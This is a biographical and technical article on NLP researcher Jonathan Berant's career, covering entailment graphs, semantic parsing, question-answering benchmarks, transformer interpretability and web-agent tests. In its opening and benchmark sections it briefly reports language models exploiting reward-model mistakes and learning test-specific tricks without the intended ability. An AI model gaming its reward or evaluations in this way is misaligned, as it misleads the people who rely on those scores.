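# Jonathan Berant: career and research, from textual entailment to language model alignment

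## Who is Jonathan Berant, and what posts has he held?

Jonathan Berant is an Israeli computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse, understand or produce human language. He is an associate professor at the Blavatnik School of Computer Science at Tel Aviv University. In recent years he has been on leave from the university, working in Seattle for Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. His research began with the narrow logical question of whether one statement follows from another. He later worked on programs that answer questions, tests that expose what such programs cannot do and, at Google, the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. His page on dblp, a large online bibliography of computer science, lists 94 conference papers and 16 journal articles up to December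 2025.

When Berant started his doctorate, researchers in natural language processing usually built a separate system for each task, whereas one general language model now does most of those tasks. People who follow AI safety are most likely to know him from a 2023 paper on how a language model can learn to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the programs that score its answers during training.

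### The field in plain terms

Hutchinson (2022), in *Giant Shift Forward*, a profile of Berant for the Azrieli Foundation, uses the search query "brazil traveller to canada need visa" to explain what changed in 2019, when Google added a model called BERT to its search engine. The word "to" shows that the traveller is going from Brazil to Canada, and with BERT the engine began to interpret that direction correctly.

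From the 1960s, programmers wrote rules for earlier systems by hand, which worked as long as the subject was small enough to write everything down. The statistical systems of the 1990s adjusted their own settings according to whether their answers were right, but people had to supply huge numbers of labelled examples. Berant told Hutchinson that "everything changed" after BERT, which learned from ordinary, unlabelled text.

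BERT's successors include the language models now in everyday use. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and so able to write and answer questions. (BERT itself fills in words missing from the middle of a passage, but the trick is the same: the text is its own answer key.)

Researchers compare systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Berant has built many benchmarks but is wary of them. His example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In 2014 a program fooled some judges by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, but nobody in the field took this for intelligence. According to Hutchinson, Berant complains that trying to pass the Turing test produces deceit, and that something similar happens with each new benchmark, with systems learning strategies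 that work on the test without acquiring the general ability it was meant to require.

Weak supervision, the last of the basic ideas, is the one Berant cares about most. It means training a machine from indirect signals that are easy to collect, such as the right answer to a question without the steps that lead to it. Take the question "What are the capitals of the states that border New York?" Without weak supervision, someone has to write out the steps for this and every other training question in a formal language the machine can run. Here, the steps are to find the states that share a land border with New York, then look up the capital of each. Under weak supervision, the machine gets only the question and the list Montpelier, Boston, Hartford, Trenton and Harrisburg, and has to find the steps itself.

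This is much cheaper, but wrong steps can also lead to a right answer. Boston is both the capital of Massachusetts and its largest city, so a program that confuses the two ideas is marked correct for Massachusetts and learns something false. On his university page, Berant says he is most excited by weak supervision "that is easy to obtain and grounded in the world" and by tasks that take several steps of inference.

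### Education and the postdoctoral years

Berant came to the subject through a linguistics course he took during his military service at the Open University, Israel's distance-learning university. "My head exploded," he told Hutchinson. He also thought he leaned towards the exact sciences, so after the army he enrolled in a joint programme in computer science and linguistics at Tel Aviv University. Four years later he began a doctorate there.

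Accounts of the starting date differ. Hutchinson gives 2007, when Berant joined the first cohort of Azrieli Fellows, graduate students in Israel supported by the Azrieli Foundation. Elsewhere the date is 2006. Both could be right if he enrolled a year before the fellowship began, though no source states this.

Ido Dagan and Jacob Goldberger of Bar-Ilan University supervised Berant's doctorate together with Eytan Ruppin. Dagan's influence is easiest to see in its subject, textual entailment. According to Bar-Ilan University, he and his colleagues established recognizing textual entailment as a research task, and in 2010 he was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. One statement entails another, in this sense, when a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. If Amazon acquires MGM Studios, then Amazon owns MGM Studios,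 but a person who acquires a second language does not own it, and a computer has to learn to distinguish the two cases. Berant's thesis, *Global Learning of Textual Entailment Graphs* (2012), joined many such inferences into networks so that each could help correct the others.

From 2012 to 2015 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, where he worked with Percy Liang and Christopher Manning. There he turned to semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. A phone assistant has to do something similar with a request for a morning flight to New York with no connections, however the user words it. His best-known work from these years is SEMPRE, a system that learned from question-answer pairs alone to turn questions into database queries. He held a second postdoctoral post at Google in Mountain View, California, in 2015–16.

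### Tel Aviv, the Allen Institute and Google DeepMind

He then returned to Tel Aviv University to join the faculty. The exact year is unclear, but his Google post ended in 2016, and the European Research Council's list of grant winners (ERC, 2018) gives Tel Aviv as his institution when he applied. Applications for that round closed in October 2017, so he had most likely started by then. Tel Aviv University's *Congratulations Dr. Jonathan Berant, Dr. Shiri Chechik and Prof. Daniel Deutch* (2018) lists him as staff with the title "Dr.", and by June 2022 he was an associate professor.

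Alongside the university post, he was a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, which was founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and had an office in Tel Aviv. Sources differ on whether he still holds the position. Berant describes it as current on his university page, and dblp lists it as a present affiliation while marking Stanford as a former one. Neither gives dates. Ask-AI's *Research Team* page lists the Allen Institute among his previous workplaces. Personal pages and bibliographies often go years without an update, so the first two sources are weak evidence that he still works there.

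Around the time he moved to Google, Berant was publicly discussing what role universities still had in his field. When Hutchinson interviewed him, the leading language model was GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable parameters, far more than a university laboratory could train. Berant said that the places able to build the world's best models were "more or less restricted to Google, Facebook and Microsoft", and that academia had to reposition itself. He thought it could, for example, work on bias, privacy and security, which the companies might neglect in their hurry.

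The profile appeared in February 2022. By June 2023 he was publishing with Google researchers on a model that operates a computer using the pixels on the screen as input, and in December 2023 he and Google colleagues released the paper on reward models. He has not given a public reason for the move, and his university page does not list a starting date for the leave. The joint papers in dblp suggest that he was working with the company by the first half of 2023.

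He kept his ties with Tel Aviv University. In May 2025 its centre for AI and data science gave him and the neurobiologist Tom Schonberg a seed grant to study whether generative AI can improve human decisions. It was one of six seed grants in a round that also funded fifteen larger projects (TAD Center, 2025). The two had already worked together on a 2024 paper on detecting a tendency to depression from people's eye movements as they read. His students in Tel Aviv also kept publishing with him while he was at Google.

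### Honors and grants

Tel Aviv University's page *Prof. Jonathan Berant* lists a Rothschild fellowship and three paper prizes. It gives no year for the fellowship, but Rothschild fellowships pay for Israeli researchers to do postdoctoral work abroad, so this one very probably funded his move to Stanford.

Berant won best student paper at the ACL's 2011 conference for "Global Learning of Typed Entailment Rules", written with Dagan and Goldberger during his doctorate. In 2014, "Modeling Biological Processes for Reading Comprehension" won best paper at the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). In this Stanford project, a program read paragraphs about biology and answered questions on how the steps of a process depend on one another. In 2019, CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge that he built with his Tel Aviv group,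 won best resource paper at the conference of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL).

A fourth prize is missing from the university's list. *Never Train from Scratch*, which Berant wrote with Ido Amos and Ankit Gupta, was one of five Outstanding Papers at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. According to Choi, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, the committee narrowed 44 candidates to about twenty before choosing the winners.

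The paper is about how to compare designs for models that read very long inputs. Researchers had been training each design from scratch on the test task. Amos, Berant and Gupta found that this makes the transformer, the design behind most language models, look much weaker than it is, and that general training beforehand improves results dramatically. The committee called the result surprising and praised the paper's simplicity. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2025), a short version, came out the following year in a conference track that reprints the best papers of other meetings.

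Tel Aviv University gave Berant one of its four Kadar Family Awards for research in 2022. The award goes each year to two senior and two junior faculty members, and the committee considers teaching and competitive grants as well as publications, according to Tel Aviv University's *Kadar Family Award for Outstanding Research Presented to Four TAU Scholars* (2022).

Berant's largest single grant on record is DELPHI, an ERC Starting Grant awarded in 2018. Starting Grants go to researchers early in their independent careers, and he was one of three winners from his school that year. The grant of €1,499,375 covered the whole cost of the project, which was planned to run from 1 April 2019 to 31 March 2024. The amount and dates come from *Computing Answers to Complex Questions in Broad Domains* on Opendata, web and dolomites, a private website's copy of the EU's open data. The project evidently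 ran longer, because the last reporting period on the page of the same title in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, ends on 31 March 2025.

Berant's proposal, which the Commission reproduces in CORDIS's *A framework for computing answers to broad and complex questions*, starts with the example of an economist who wants to know what fraction of last year's five fastest-growing countries raised their CO2 emissions. The facts are all public, but the systems of 2018 could handle either simple questions on any subject or complex questions on a narrow one. This question is complex and could draw on sources of any kind.

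To answer it, a person would rank countries by growth and keep the top five, look up each one's emissions for two consecutive years, count the rises and divide by five. Berant proposed that the computer do the same. One part of the system would break the question into a formal plan of smaller questions. A neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from data) would answer each one, and the system would compute the final answer from those results. He argued that formal plans are good at combining meanings and easy for a person to inspect, while neural networks cope better with the looseness of ordinary wording.

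Language models made part of this plan outdated while the project was still running. In its project report on CORDIS, the group calls the models' effect on the field dramatic and commits to studying settings where a model sees few or no training examples. CORDIS credits 23 papers to the grant, all from 2020 and 2021, so its list leaves out the later years.

### Where he works now

The best evidence for Berant's present position is his own page. In an earlier version, he wrote that he was on sabbatical at Google DeepMind in Seattle and would take no students until summer 2025. A copy stored on 31 August 2026 lists him as on leave at Google in Seattle, with no new students until summer 2026, so his absence lasted at least a year longer than he first planned. That summer was almost over when the copy was stored, so he may have extended his leave again, or the page may have been out of date.

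His publications are consistent with his having stayed at Google at least through 2025. dblp lists two papers from December 2025 that he wrote with Jacob Eisenstein and Adam Fisch, his regular co-authors at Google, and he is the first author of one.

Ask-AI, which sells AI software for the workplace, names Berant as its chief scientist on an undated page saved in December 2025. The company is the only source for this post. Its founder and chief executive is Alon Talmor, the lead author of CommonsenseQA. The page also lists Google and DeepMind among Berant's previous employers, which is hard to reconcile with Berant's own page from eight months later.

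By every account, he is still an associate professor at Tel Aviv University. No public source from after August 2026 shows whether he has returned to teaching there or remains in Seattle.

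## What did he build as a doctoral student and postdoc?

People can state the same fact in many ways, and a computer searching for that fact has to recognise all of them. For example, "Japan annexed Okinawa" answers "Which country controls Okinawa?" without using the word "control". For his doctorate, Berant built large collections of rules that link such phrases to one another. At Stanford, he instead linked phrases to database entries so that a program could look up answers to questions.

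### Entailment graphs

His thesis was on textual entailment, which can hold in one direction but not the other. For example, annexing a place entails controlling it, but a country can control a place without annexing it.

Berant studied entailment between phrases with two open slots, such as "X annexes Y". A rule like "X annexes Y → X controls Y" holds whatever names fill the slots, so one rule can apply to thousands of sentences. Most earlier methods evaluated each possible rule separately, often by checking whether the two phrases appear with the same names in a large body of text. This works badly for rare phrases because they appear with few names.

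Berant and his supervisors, Ido Dagan and Jacob Goldberger, judged the rules as a set, using the fact that entailment is transitive: if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. They represented the rules as an entailment graph, in which the nodes are phrases and the arrows between them are rules. In *Global learning of focused entailment graphs* (2010), they built small graphs, each around one topic such as nausea, and improved on simpler methods by more than 10%.

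Transitivity can fail when a word has several senses. Buying something entails acquiring it, and "acquire" can also mean "learn", but buying something doesn't entail learning it. Berant, Dagan and Goldberger (2011), in *Global Learning of Typed Entailment Rules*, reduced this problem by giving every slot a type, such as country, drug or disease. With types, acquiring a company and acquiring a language are different nodes, so the graph can link the first to owning without linking the second.

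Their method has two steps. In the first, a classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort cases into classes) estimates the probability P that a given arrow is correct. Its training examples came from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations that people had compiled by hand. WordNet lists "play" as more general than "beat", for instance, so "one team beats another → one team plays another" became an example of a correct rule. The classifier combines eleven measures of how far two phrases share the same names. The probability then becomes a score:

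w = log(P / (1 − P)) + c

The constant c controls how many arrows the graph has. At −0.6, the value that worked best, an arrow needs a probability of about 65% to get a positive score.

In the second step, an integer linear program chooses the arrows. This is a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers and a solver looks for the highest possible total under a list of constraints. Here x_ij is 1 if the graph keeps the arrow from phrase i to phrase j, and 0 if it does not. The solver maximises the sum of the scores of the arrows it keeps, subject to this constraint for every three phrases:

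x_ij + x_jk − x_ik ≤ 1

If the solver kept the arrows from i to j and from j to k but dropped the one from i to k, the left side would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which violates the constraint.

In an invented example that ignores arrows in the opposite directions, "acquire → buy" scores 2, "buy → own" scores 1.5 and "acquire → own" scores −0.5. Judged alone, "acquire → own" would be rejected because its score is negative. But keeping only the other two arrows, for a total of 3.5, would break the transitivity rule. Keeping all three gives 3.0, and no other permitted set gives more than 2, so the solver accepts "acquire → own" despite the weak direct evidence for it. The rule can also make the solver reject an arrow with a positive score. If "acquire → own" had scored −2, all three arrows would total only 1.5, so the solver would keep only "acquire → buy", which scores 2, and drop "buy → own".

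The data for the 2011 paper came from Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington, where Berant was a visitor. It contained a million short statements that a program had extracted from the web, with 10,672 different typed phrases. Rules can only connect phrases with the same pair of types, so the phrases fell into 2,303 separate graphs, the largest with 118 phrases. To test the method, Berant and colleagues labelled every possible arrow in ten graphs by hand and found 3,427 correct rules among about 39,000 candidates.

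| Method | Share of correct rules found (recall) | Share of proposed rules that were correct (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 30.8% | 37.5% | 33.8 |
| Classifier with transitivity | 43.4% | 42.2% | 42.8 |

F1 is an average of recall and precision that is high only when both are high. The gain of nine points is large. At about the same precision, the method also found twice as many correct rules as the collection the Washington group had already released from the same data. But a precision of 42% means more than half of the proposed rules were wrong. The team released 29,732 rules at this setting, so users had to treat them as hints. A stricter setting raised precision to 75% but found only 15% of the correct rules.

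The other weakness was speed. The number of transitivity constraints grows with the cube of the number of phrases, and a graph of 118 phrases has about 1.6 million of them. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the graphs grow. The 2011 paper already used two shortcuts that still guarantee the best answer. The program split each graph into parts with no promising arrows between them, and added a constraint only when a trial solution violated it. Even so, it failed on three of the largest graphs.

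In *Efficient Tree-based Approximation for Entailment Graph Learning* (2012), Berant, Dagan and colleagues gave up the guarantee. They had noticed that entailment graphs look like trees, because rules usually lead from a specific phrase to a more general one. For example, a disease that is epidemic in a country is common there, and one that is common there occurs there. "Annex" is an exception, since annexing a place entails both invading it and making it part of the country, and neither of those entails the other. Such cases are rare. In seven graphs that the team checked by hand, deleting at most 5% of the correct arrows removed them all.

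If each phrase has only one direct generalisation, a program can quickly improve the graph by removing one phrase at a time and putting it back in the best place. At the setting where both methods did best, this approximation was ten times faster than the exact method, with an F1 of 0.41 compared with 0.43. F1 was 0.34 without transitivity, so the approximation kept most of transitivity's benefit.

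"Efficient Global Learning of Entailment Graphs" (2015) aimed to build single graphs of ten thousand phrases or more, which were still far out of reach. Berant, Dagan and Goldberger worked on it with Noga Alon, a Tel Aviv mathematician known for his work on graphs, and they handled graphs of about 20,000 phrases. Researchers continued to use the idea after the original software fell out of use. In a lecture at Gothenburg, the Edinburgh linguist Mark Steedman (Steedman, 2020) used the paper's transitivity constraint to support a link from "buy" to "own" that had a probability of only 0.4 on direct evidence. More recent systems use a language model to score the links.

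### SEMPRE and learning from answers

A semantic parser produces a formal expression called a logical form. Until about 2013, most semantic parsers either needed experts to write the logical form of every training question or worked only in a narrow domain, such as flight bookings. In *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (2013), Berant, Andrew Chou, Roy Frostig and Percy Liang tried to remove both limits with a system they called SEMPRE.

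SEMPRE answered questions using Freebase, Google's public database of 596 million facts about 41 million people, places and things. Each fact had three parts, such as (BarackObama, PlaceOfBirth, Honolulu), and the middle part was one of about 19,000 properties. The main difficulty was finding the few properties that mattered for a given question.

To answer "Which college did Obama go to?", an example from the paper, SEMPRE first looks up the words in a lexicon, which links "college" to the database type University and "Obama" to the entry for Barack Obama. The team built the lexicon automatically from 15 million statements that a program had extracted from web pages. Their process, which they called alignment, matches a phrase to a database property if the two connect many of the same pairs. For instance, "born in" often connects the same people and places as PlaceOfBirth. The lexicon also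 records types, because "born in" means something different before a date.

The words "go to" are too vague for this. People go to colleges, but also to shops and funerals. So SEMPRE uses a step called bridging, which ignores the words and looks at what stands on either side of the gap. It has a university and a person, and it tries every property in Freebase that can connect the two types. One of them is Education. The result is this logical form:

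Type.University ⊓ Education.BarackObama

The symbol ⊓ means "both", so the expression matches everything that is a university and appears in Obama's education record. When SEMPRE runs it on the database, it returns Occidental College and Columbia University.

SEMPRE also produces many wrong logical forms on the way. In one question about the American system of government, the phrase "United States" matched 231 database entries and the word "have" matched 203 properties. The system therefore has to rank its candidates, and it does so with a log-linear model. Each candidate d for a question x gets a total s(d), the weighted sum of its features, and its probability is

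p(d | x) = exp(s(d)) / Σ exp(s(d′))

where the sum runs over all the candidates d′. The features include how well a phrase matched a property and which kinds of words the system skipped. Another feature is the number of answers that come back from the database, since people usually ask questions that have an answer, often just one. Without the features for the number of answers, accuracy on questions used during development fell from 32.9% to 28.0%. Asked how many people were at the 2006 World Cup final, the weakened system chose a property called PeopleInvolved, for which the database had no entry, over SoccerMatchAttendance.

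SEMPRE learned by weak supervision, from questions and answers alone. For each training question, it built a list of candidates, ran them on Freebase and checked which ones returned the right answer. It then adjusted its weights to raise the combined probability of those candidates. The weights all started at zero, so the first lists contained few good candidates, but those few improved the weights, which brought more good candidates onto the list in the next round. One full run over the training questions took about 600,000 database queries.

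Like other weak supervision, this rewards logical forms that are right by accident. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that answers where someone died by looking up their place of birth, which is right whenever the two places are the same. Most people die somewhere other than their birthplace, so training on many examples usually corrects the mistake, but a rare property may have too few examples.

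### WebQuestions and the scores that followed

Free917, the existing test for Freebase parsers, had only 917 questions, written with the database's properties in mind. SEMPRE got 62% of Free917's test questions right. The best earlier system had reached 59%, although it was trained on complete logical forms.

Berant and colleagues wanted a test with questions closer to those people really ask. They started with "Where was Barack Obama born?" and sent parts of the question to Google Suggest, the service that completes search queries. This returned new questions, which they fed back in until they had a million. They gave a random 100,000 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, paying three cents a question. The workers had to choose an answer from the Freebase page of the person or thing in the question, or mark the question as unanswerable.

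At least two workers gave the same answer for 6,642 of the questions, and the final dataset, WebQuestions, contains 5,810. Because only about one question in fifteen was kept, a score on WebQuestions is weak evidence of how a system would do on all the questions people type into a search engine. Some of the answers are also doubtful. When asked what James Madison was most famous for, the workers chose "President of the United States" because authorship of the Bill of Rights was not among the options.

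SEMPRE scored 31.4% on the test questions, with partial credit for incomplete lists. A version without bridging and some of the main features scored 26.9%. The size of Freebase was a common cause of error. In a question about the start of the battle of New Orleans, for example, the system identified the city instead of the battle. Grammar caused other errors. When asked "Where did Walt Disney live before he died?", the system gave the place where he died.

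A year later, *Semantic Parsing via Paraphrasing* (Berant and Liang, 2014) reversed the process. The system starts with an entry that the question mentions, generates several hundred possible logical forms and writes each one out as a clumsy English question. It then picks the question closest in meaning to the user's. For "What party did Clay establish?", the candidates include "What political party founded by Henry Clay?" and "What event involved the people Henry Clay?" The first is the better paraphrase, and its logical form returns the Whig Party.

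This approach lets a system learn about paraphrases from text unrelated to Freebase. Berant and Liang used 18 million pairs of questions that WikiAnswers users had marked as meaning the same thing. The approach also brought Berant back to entailment, his doctoral subject, because two sentences are paraphrases when each entails the other.

The new system scored 39.9% on WebQuestions, about four points higher than the 35.7% Berant and Liang got when they ran the public SEMPRE software themselves. That is a fairer comparison than the 31.4% reported in the 2013 paper. They also checked whether the gain came from generating better candidates. When they let the old system use the properties in the new candidates, a correct logical form was available for 64.5% of the development questions, but the old system chose a correct one for only 32.2%, so most of the improvement must have come from the paraphrase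 model.

Berant and Liang's next paper, "Imitation Learning of Agenda-based Semantic Parsers" (2015), was mainly about speed. SEMPRE built its logical forms in a fixed order and discarded most of the pieces. The new parser learned which piece to work on next by imitating choices that had led to correct answers. It built about a tenth as many pieces and ran six to nine times faster. It scored 49.7 on WebQuestions, but a fixed-order parser with the same features did about as well, so the new search order does not explain the rise in accuracy. Another group reached 52.5 in the same year.

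### Biology, new domains and reinforcement learning

With Christopher Manning, Berant applied the ideas of his doctorate to biology textbooks. In "Learning Biological Processes with Global Constraints" (2013), their program extracted the events in a process and the relations between them, making these decisions jointly so that they formed a consistent graph. "Modeling Biological Processes for Reading Comprehension" (2014), which won a prize, added question answering. The program first turned a paragraph into a graph of which events cause, enable or prevent others, then translated each question into a query on that graph. This method suited questions about what would happen if one step failed, whose answers may not appear in any single sentence.

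"Building a Semantic Parser Overnight" (2015), by Yushi Wang, Berant and Percy Liang, describes how to build a parser for a new domain with no training questions to start from. As in the paraphrasing paper, a simple grammar generates logical forms together with clumsy English versions. Crowd workers then rewrite the clumsy English as natural questions, so each question is paired with a correct logical form that nobody had to write by hand. The team tried this in seven domains and could build a usable parser for a new one in a few hours.

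Berant worked on *Neural Symbolic Machines* while at Google. Its first author is Chen Liang, then an intern there, not Percy Liang. The system has two main parts, which the paper calls the programmer and the computer. The programmer is a neural network that reads a question and writes a short program one symbol at a time. The computer is an ordinary interpreter that runs the program on Freebase. It also limits the programmer to valid symbols at each step. After the entry for a person, for example, the network can choose only properties that person has in the database.

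Liang and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a reward according to the result. Here the reward depended on how well the program's answer matched the correct one. Almost every program written by the untrained network received no reward, so it had little to learn from at first. The team therefore searched for the best program they could find for each question, preferring shorter ones, and kept showing these programs to the network during reinforcement learning. Some of them were right by accident, as in the birthplace example. But during reinforcement learning the network also encountered programs that failed, which helped it to distinguish similar properties, such as parents and siblings. Among systems trained only on answers, it set a new record on a version of WebQuestions to which other researchers had added the correct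 database queries.

That version helped keep the dataset in use after Google closed Freebase. *WikiWebQuestions (WWQ) Dataset*, which describes a successor built on the open database Wikidata, calls Freebase deprecated but notes that its benchmarks still dominate research on answering questions from databases. It also praises WebQuestions for reflecting what real users ask, which was Berant and his co-authors' aim in using Google Suggest.

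## What did his Tel Aviv group find, and who came out of it?

SEMPRE could answer a question only if Freebase held the facts. But people also rely on knowledge that no database contains because it is too obvious to write down. In Tel Aviv, Berant and his students built tests of this unstated knowledge, and soon found that such tests could make models look better than they were. They also began to study what happens inside a language model.

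### CommonsenseQA

Most people who are told that Simon heard a lawn mower will assume that the mower was close to him and probably outdoors. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) wanted thousands of questions that depend on this kind of knowledge, with wrong answers that a machine could not rule out by simple word association.

They started from ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts and the relations between them. A crowd worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three others with the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", all places on a river. The worker then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. For "bridge", one worker asked where to stand to see the water fall and stay dry. Finally, the worker chose a fourth option from ConceptNet and made up a fifth.

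This produced 12,247 questions at 33 cents each. The larger version of BERT got 55.9% right, compared with 20% for guessing and 88.9% for people. The human figure is based on the majority vote of five people on 100 questions, so one person would probably score lower. Most of the difficulty came from the wrong answers. When the team replaced them with random concepts, BERT scored 92.3%.

Talmor and colleagues estimated that even with 100,000 examples, BERT would reach only about 75%. Better models rather than more data closed the gap with human performance. In 2021 Microsoft researchers reported 89.4%, just above the human score.

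### Models that learn the question writers

Ten workers wrote more than 85% of CommonsenseQA. If one of them tends to phrase right answers in a certain way, a model can learn that habit and score well without any common sense. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for this problem in CommonsenseQA and two datasets from other groups, OpenBookQA (science questions) and MNLI (pairs of sentences to test for entailment).

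In the first experiment, they told BERT who had written each example. If the writer made no difference, this should not have helped.

| Dataset | Number of writers | Accuracy without writer's identity | Accuracy with writer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA is small enough to be due to chance. BERT could also identify the writer from the text alone, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA.

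Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by writers whose work was not used in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for every group of new writers. On CommonsenseQA, it fell for two of the five groups, and the results varied widely between runs.

Accuracy could fall on new writers' questions just because those questions were harder. To check, the team took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that person's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets, which would be very unlikely if the questions were just hard. On MNLI, which has more writers and far more examples, accuracy hardly changed. Geva and colleagues recommended that the people who write a benchmark's test questions write none of its training questions.

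### Did Aristotle use a laptop?

The group followed this advice in its next major benchmark, StrategyQA, for which 23 people wrote the training questions and six others wrote the test. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, were interested in questions that take several steps but give no hint of what the steps are. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" tells the reader what to look up. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" needs the same three steps, but a system has to think of them:

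1. Find out when Aristotle lived.
2. Find out when the laptop was invented.
3. Check whether the two periods overlap.

To get varied questions, the team gave each writer a random Wikipedia title and a required answer, yes or no. The team then tested each new question on several models and rejected it if most of them answered correctly. Some of these models were regularly retrained on the accepted questions, so a writer could not reuse a trick for long. More than half of the questions failed this check. Other workers split the remaining 2,780 into steps and found Wikipedia paragraphs to support each step.

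The team answered a sample of 100 questions with 87% accuracy, using Wikipedia. Their best system, built on an improved version of BERT called RoBERTa, reached about 66% in the paper's summary and 63.6% in its test results table. Always answering "no" would give 53.9%. Searching Wikipedia did not help, mainly because the search found few of the right paragraphs. When the team supplied those paragraphs, accuracy rose to 70.7%, and adding the correct steps raised it only to 72.0%. But the models used to filter the questions were also versions of RoBERTa, so the benchmark was bound to be especially hard for RoBERTa.

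Google researchers used both CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA in their 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Geva and colleagues had paid people to write steps of this kind. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, and the leading laboratories test their models on much harder ones.

### What feed-forward layers store

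Benchmarks show what a model gets right, but not how. A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers let each word draw on the words before it, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the model's parameters, but in 2020 most research was on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that they work like a memory:

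FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each row of the matrix K is a key, and multiplying x by it measures how well the text matches that key. The function f turns negative matches into zero. Each key has a value, the corresponding row of V, and the layer adds up the values, weighted by how well their keys matched.

Other researchers had already noticed the resemblance to a memory, and Geva and colleagues wanted to know what the memory contained. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each key, they found the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows, whatever their wording. In general,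 keys in lower layers responded to wording and those in upper layers to topics.

The students found patterns for every key, 3.6 on average, and 65–80% of the texts fit at least one of them. Because people easily see patterns in small samples, a pattern counted only if it occurred in at least three of the 25 texts. However, only one student examined each key.

The evidence about the values is weaker. The team converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the text that best matched the key. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers and agreed up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, which is low but thousands of times more often than chance.

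A layer usually combines many memories rather than returning just one. A typical text activates hundreds of memories at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. Finding a key that responds to television shows therefore isn't enough to predict what the model will write about them.

Other researchers have used the same approach to study models of speech, as in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024), and of code, as in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024). It has also become a standard of comparison for sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate a model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. The memories come with the model and need no extra training, and one study found them nearly as easy to interpret (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are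 Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

### AssistantBench

By 2024 the group was testing web agents, in which a language model operates a browser. For *AssistantBench*, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) collected 214 tasks from 53 people, 35 of them specialists in fields such as biology and geography. Each task takes a person at least several minutes. For example, an agent looking for an early-morning fitness class near a certain place in New York has to find the gyms on a map, then open each gym's website and read the timetable.

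On the 181 test tasks, a leading agent called SeeAct scored 4.1%, and the team's own agent, which also kept a plan and notes, scored 11.1%. Both used GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 22.2% on its own without web access. The model alone answered nearly every question, mostly wrongly, but earned partial credit, while the agents often failed to find their way around a website and gave no answer. The highest scores came from using the team's agent first, then the model alone if the agent gave no answer. This combination scored 25.2% with GPT-4 Turbo and 26.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4 Turbo version got the answer exactly right in only 9.9% of tasks.

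Later models have done better. On Princeton University's *AssistantBench* leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% and GPT-5 35.2%. These scores come from a single run on 33 tasks, so the gap between the two models is about one task. The 33 are probably Yoran and colleagues' development set, which contains no specialist tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2024. Some answers may also be out of date, since the team expected about 41% of them to stay correct for a year but not necessarily much longer.

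The AssistantBench leaderboard has no models newer than September 2025, and its host, Princeton University's *HAL* site, has stopped adding new ones. On BrowseComp, another test of difficult web research, GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5%, according to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. The best current agents would therefore probably far exceed AssistantBench's published scores.

### Sentences that mislead people and models

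In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and language models the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked both whether the man hunted the deer. This is a garden-path sentence. Readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, then have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "ran".

Strictly, the sentence does not entail that he hunted the deer, but he may have done. The team counted "no" as correct, so some people marked wrong for answering "yes" may have made a reasonable guess. Other sentences in the study avoid this problem. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself, so he did not wash the dog.

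The participants saw one word at a time, and each read a single test sentence. They correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of the misleading ones. They did better when the team reordered the sentence to remove the ambiguity ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"). Replacing the deer with a child, which made hunting implausible, helped even more. Readers evidently relied on what usually happens at least as much as on grammar.

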